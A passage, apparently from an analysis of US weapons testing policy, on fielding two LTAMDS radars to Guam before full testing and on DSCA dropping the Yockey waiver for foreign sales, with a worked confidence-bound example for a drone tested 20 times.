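When testers cannot bound the probability of failure, officials can limit the harm by fielding fewer systems. The army plans to send two specially configured LTAMDS radars to Guam in the 2027 fiscal year, after tests that will not cover cybersecurity. DOT&E intends to publish a separate early fielding report on them, and wants the army to run the full operational test later on production radars. This keeps officials from judging the whole fleet by limited evidence from two prototypes, but it does less to protect the people on Guam, who will depend on those two radars.

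Until recently, selling major US equipment abroad before it had completed sufficient operational testing required a special approval, the Yockey waiver. DSCA, the Pentagon agency that manages such sales, has removed that requirement and told the agencies handling a sale to communicate the risk instead. For a truck or a radar, they can draw on experience with similar equipment. But if they sold the drone after 20 trials without an error, they could tell the buyer with 95% confidence only that its average error rate is no higher than 14% for the mix of vehicles in the American profile, and the buyer's forces may meet a different mix.
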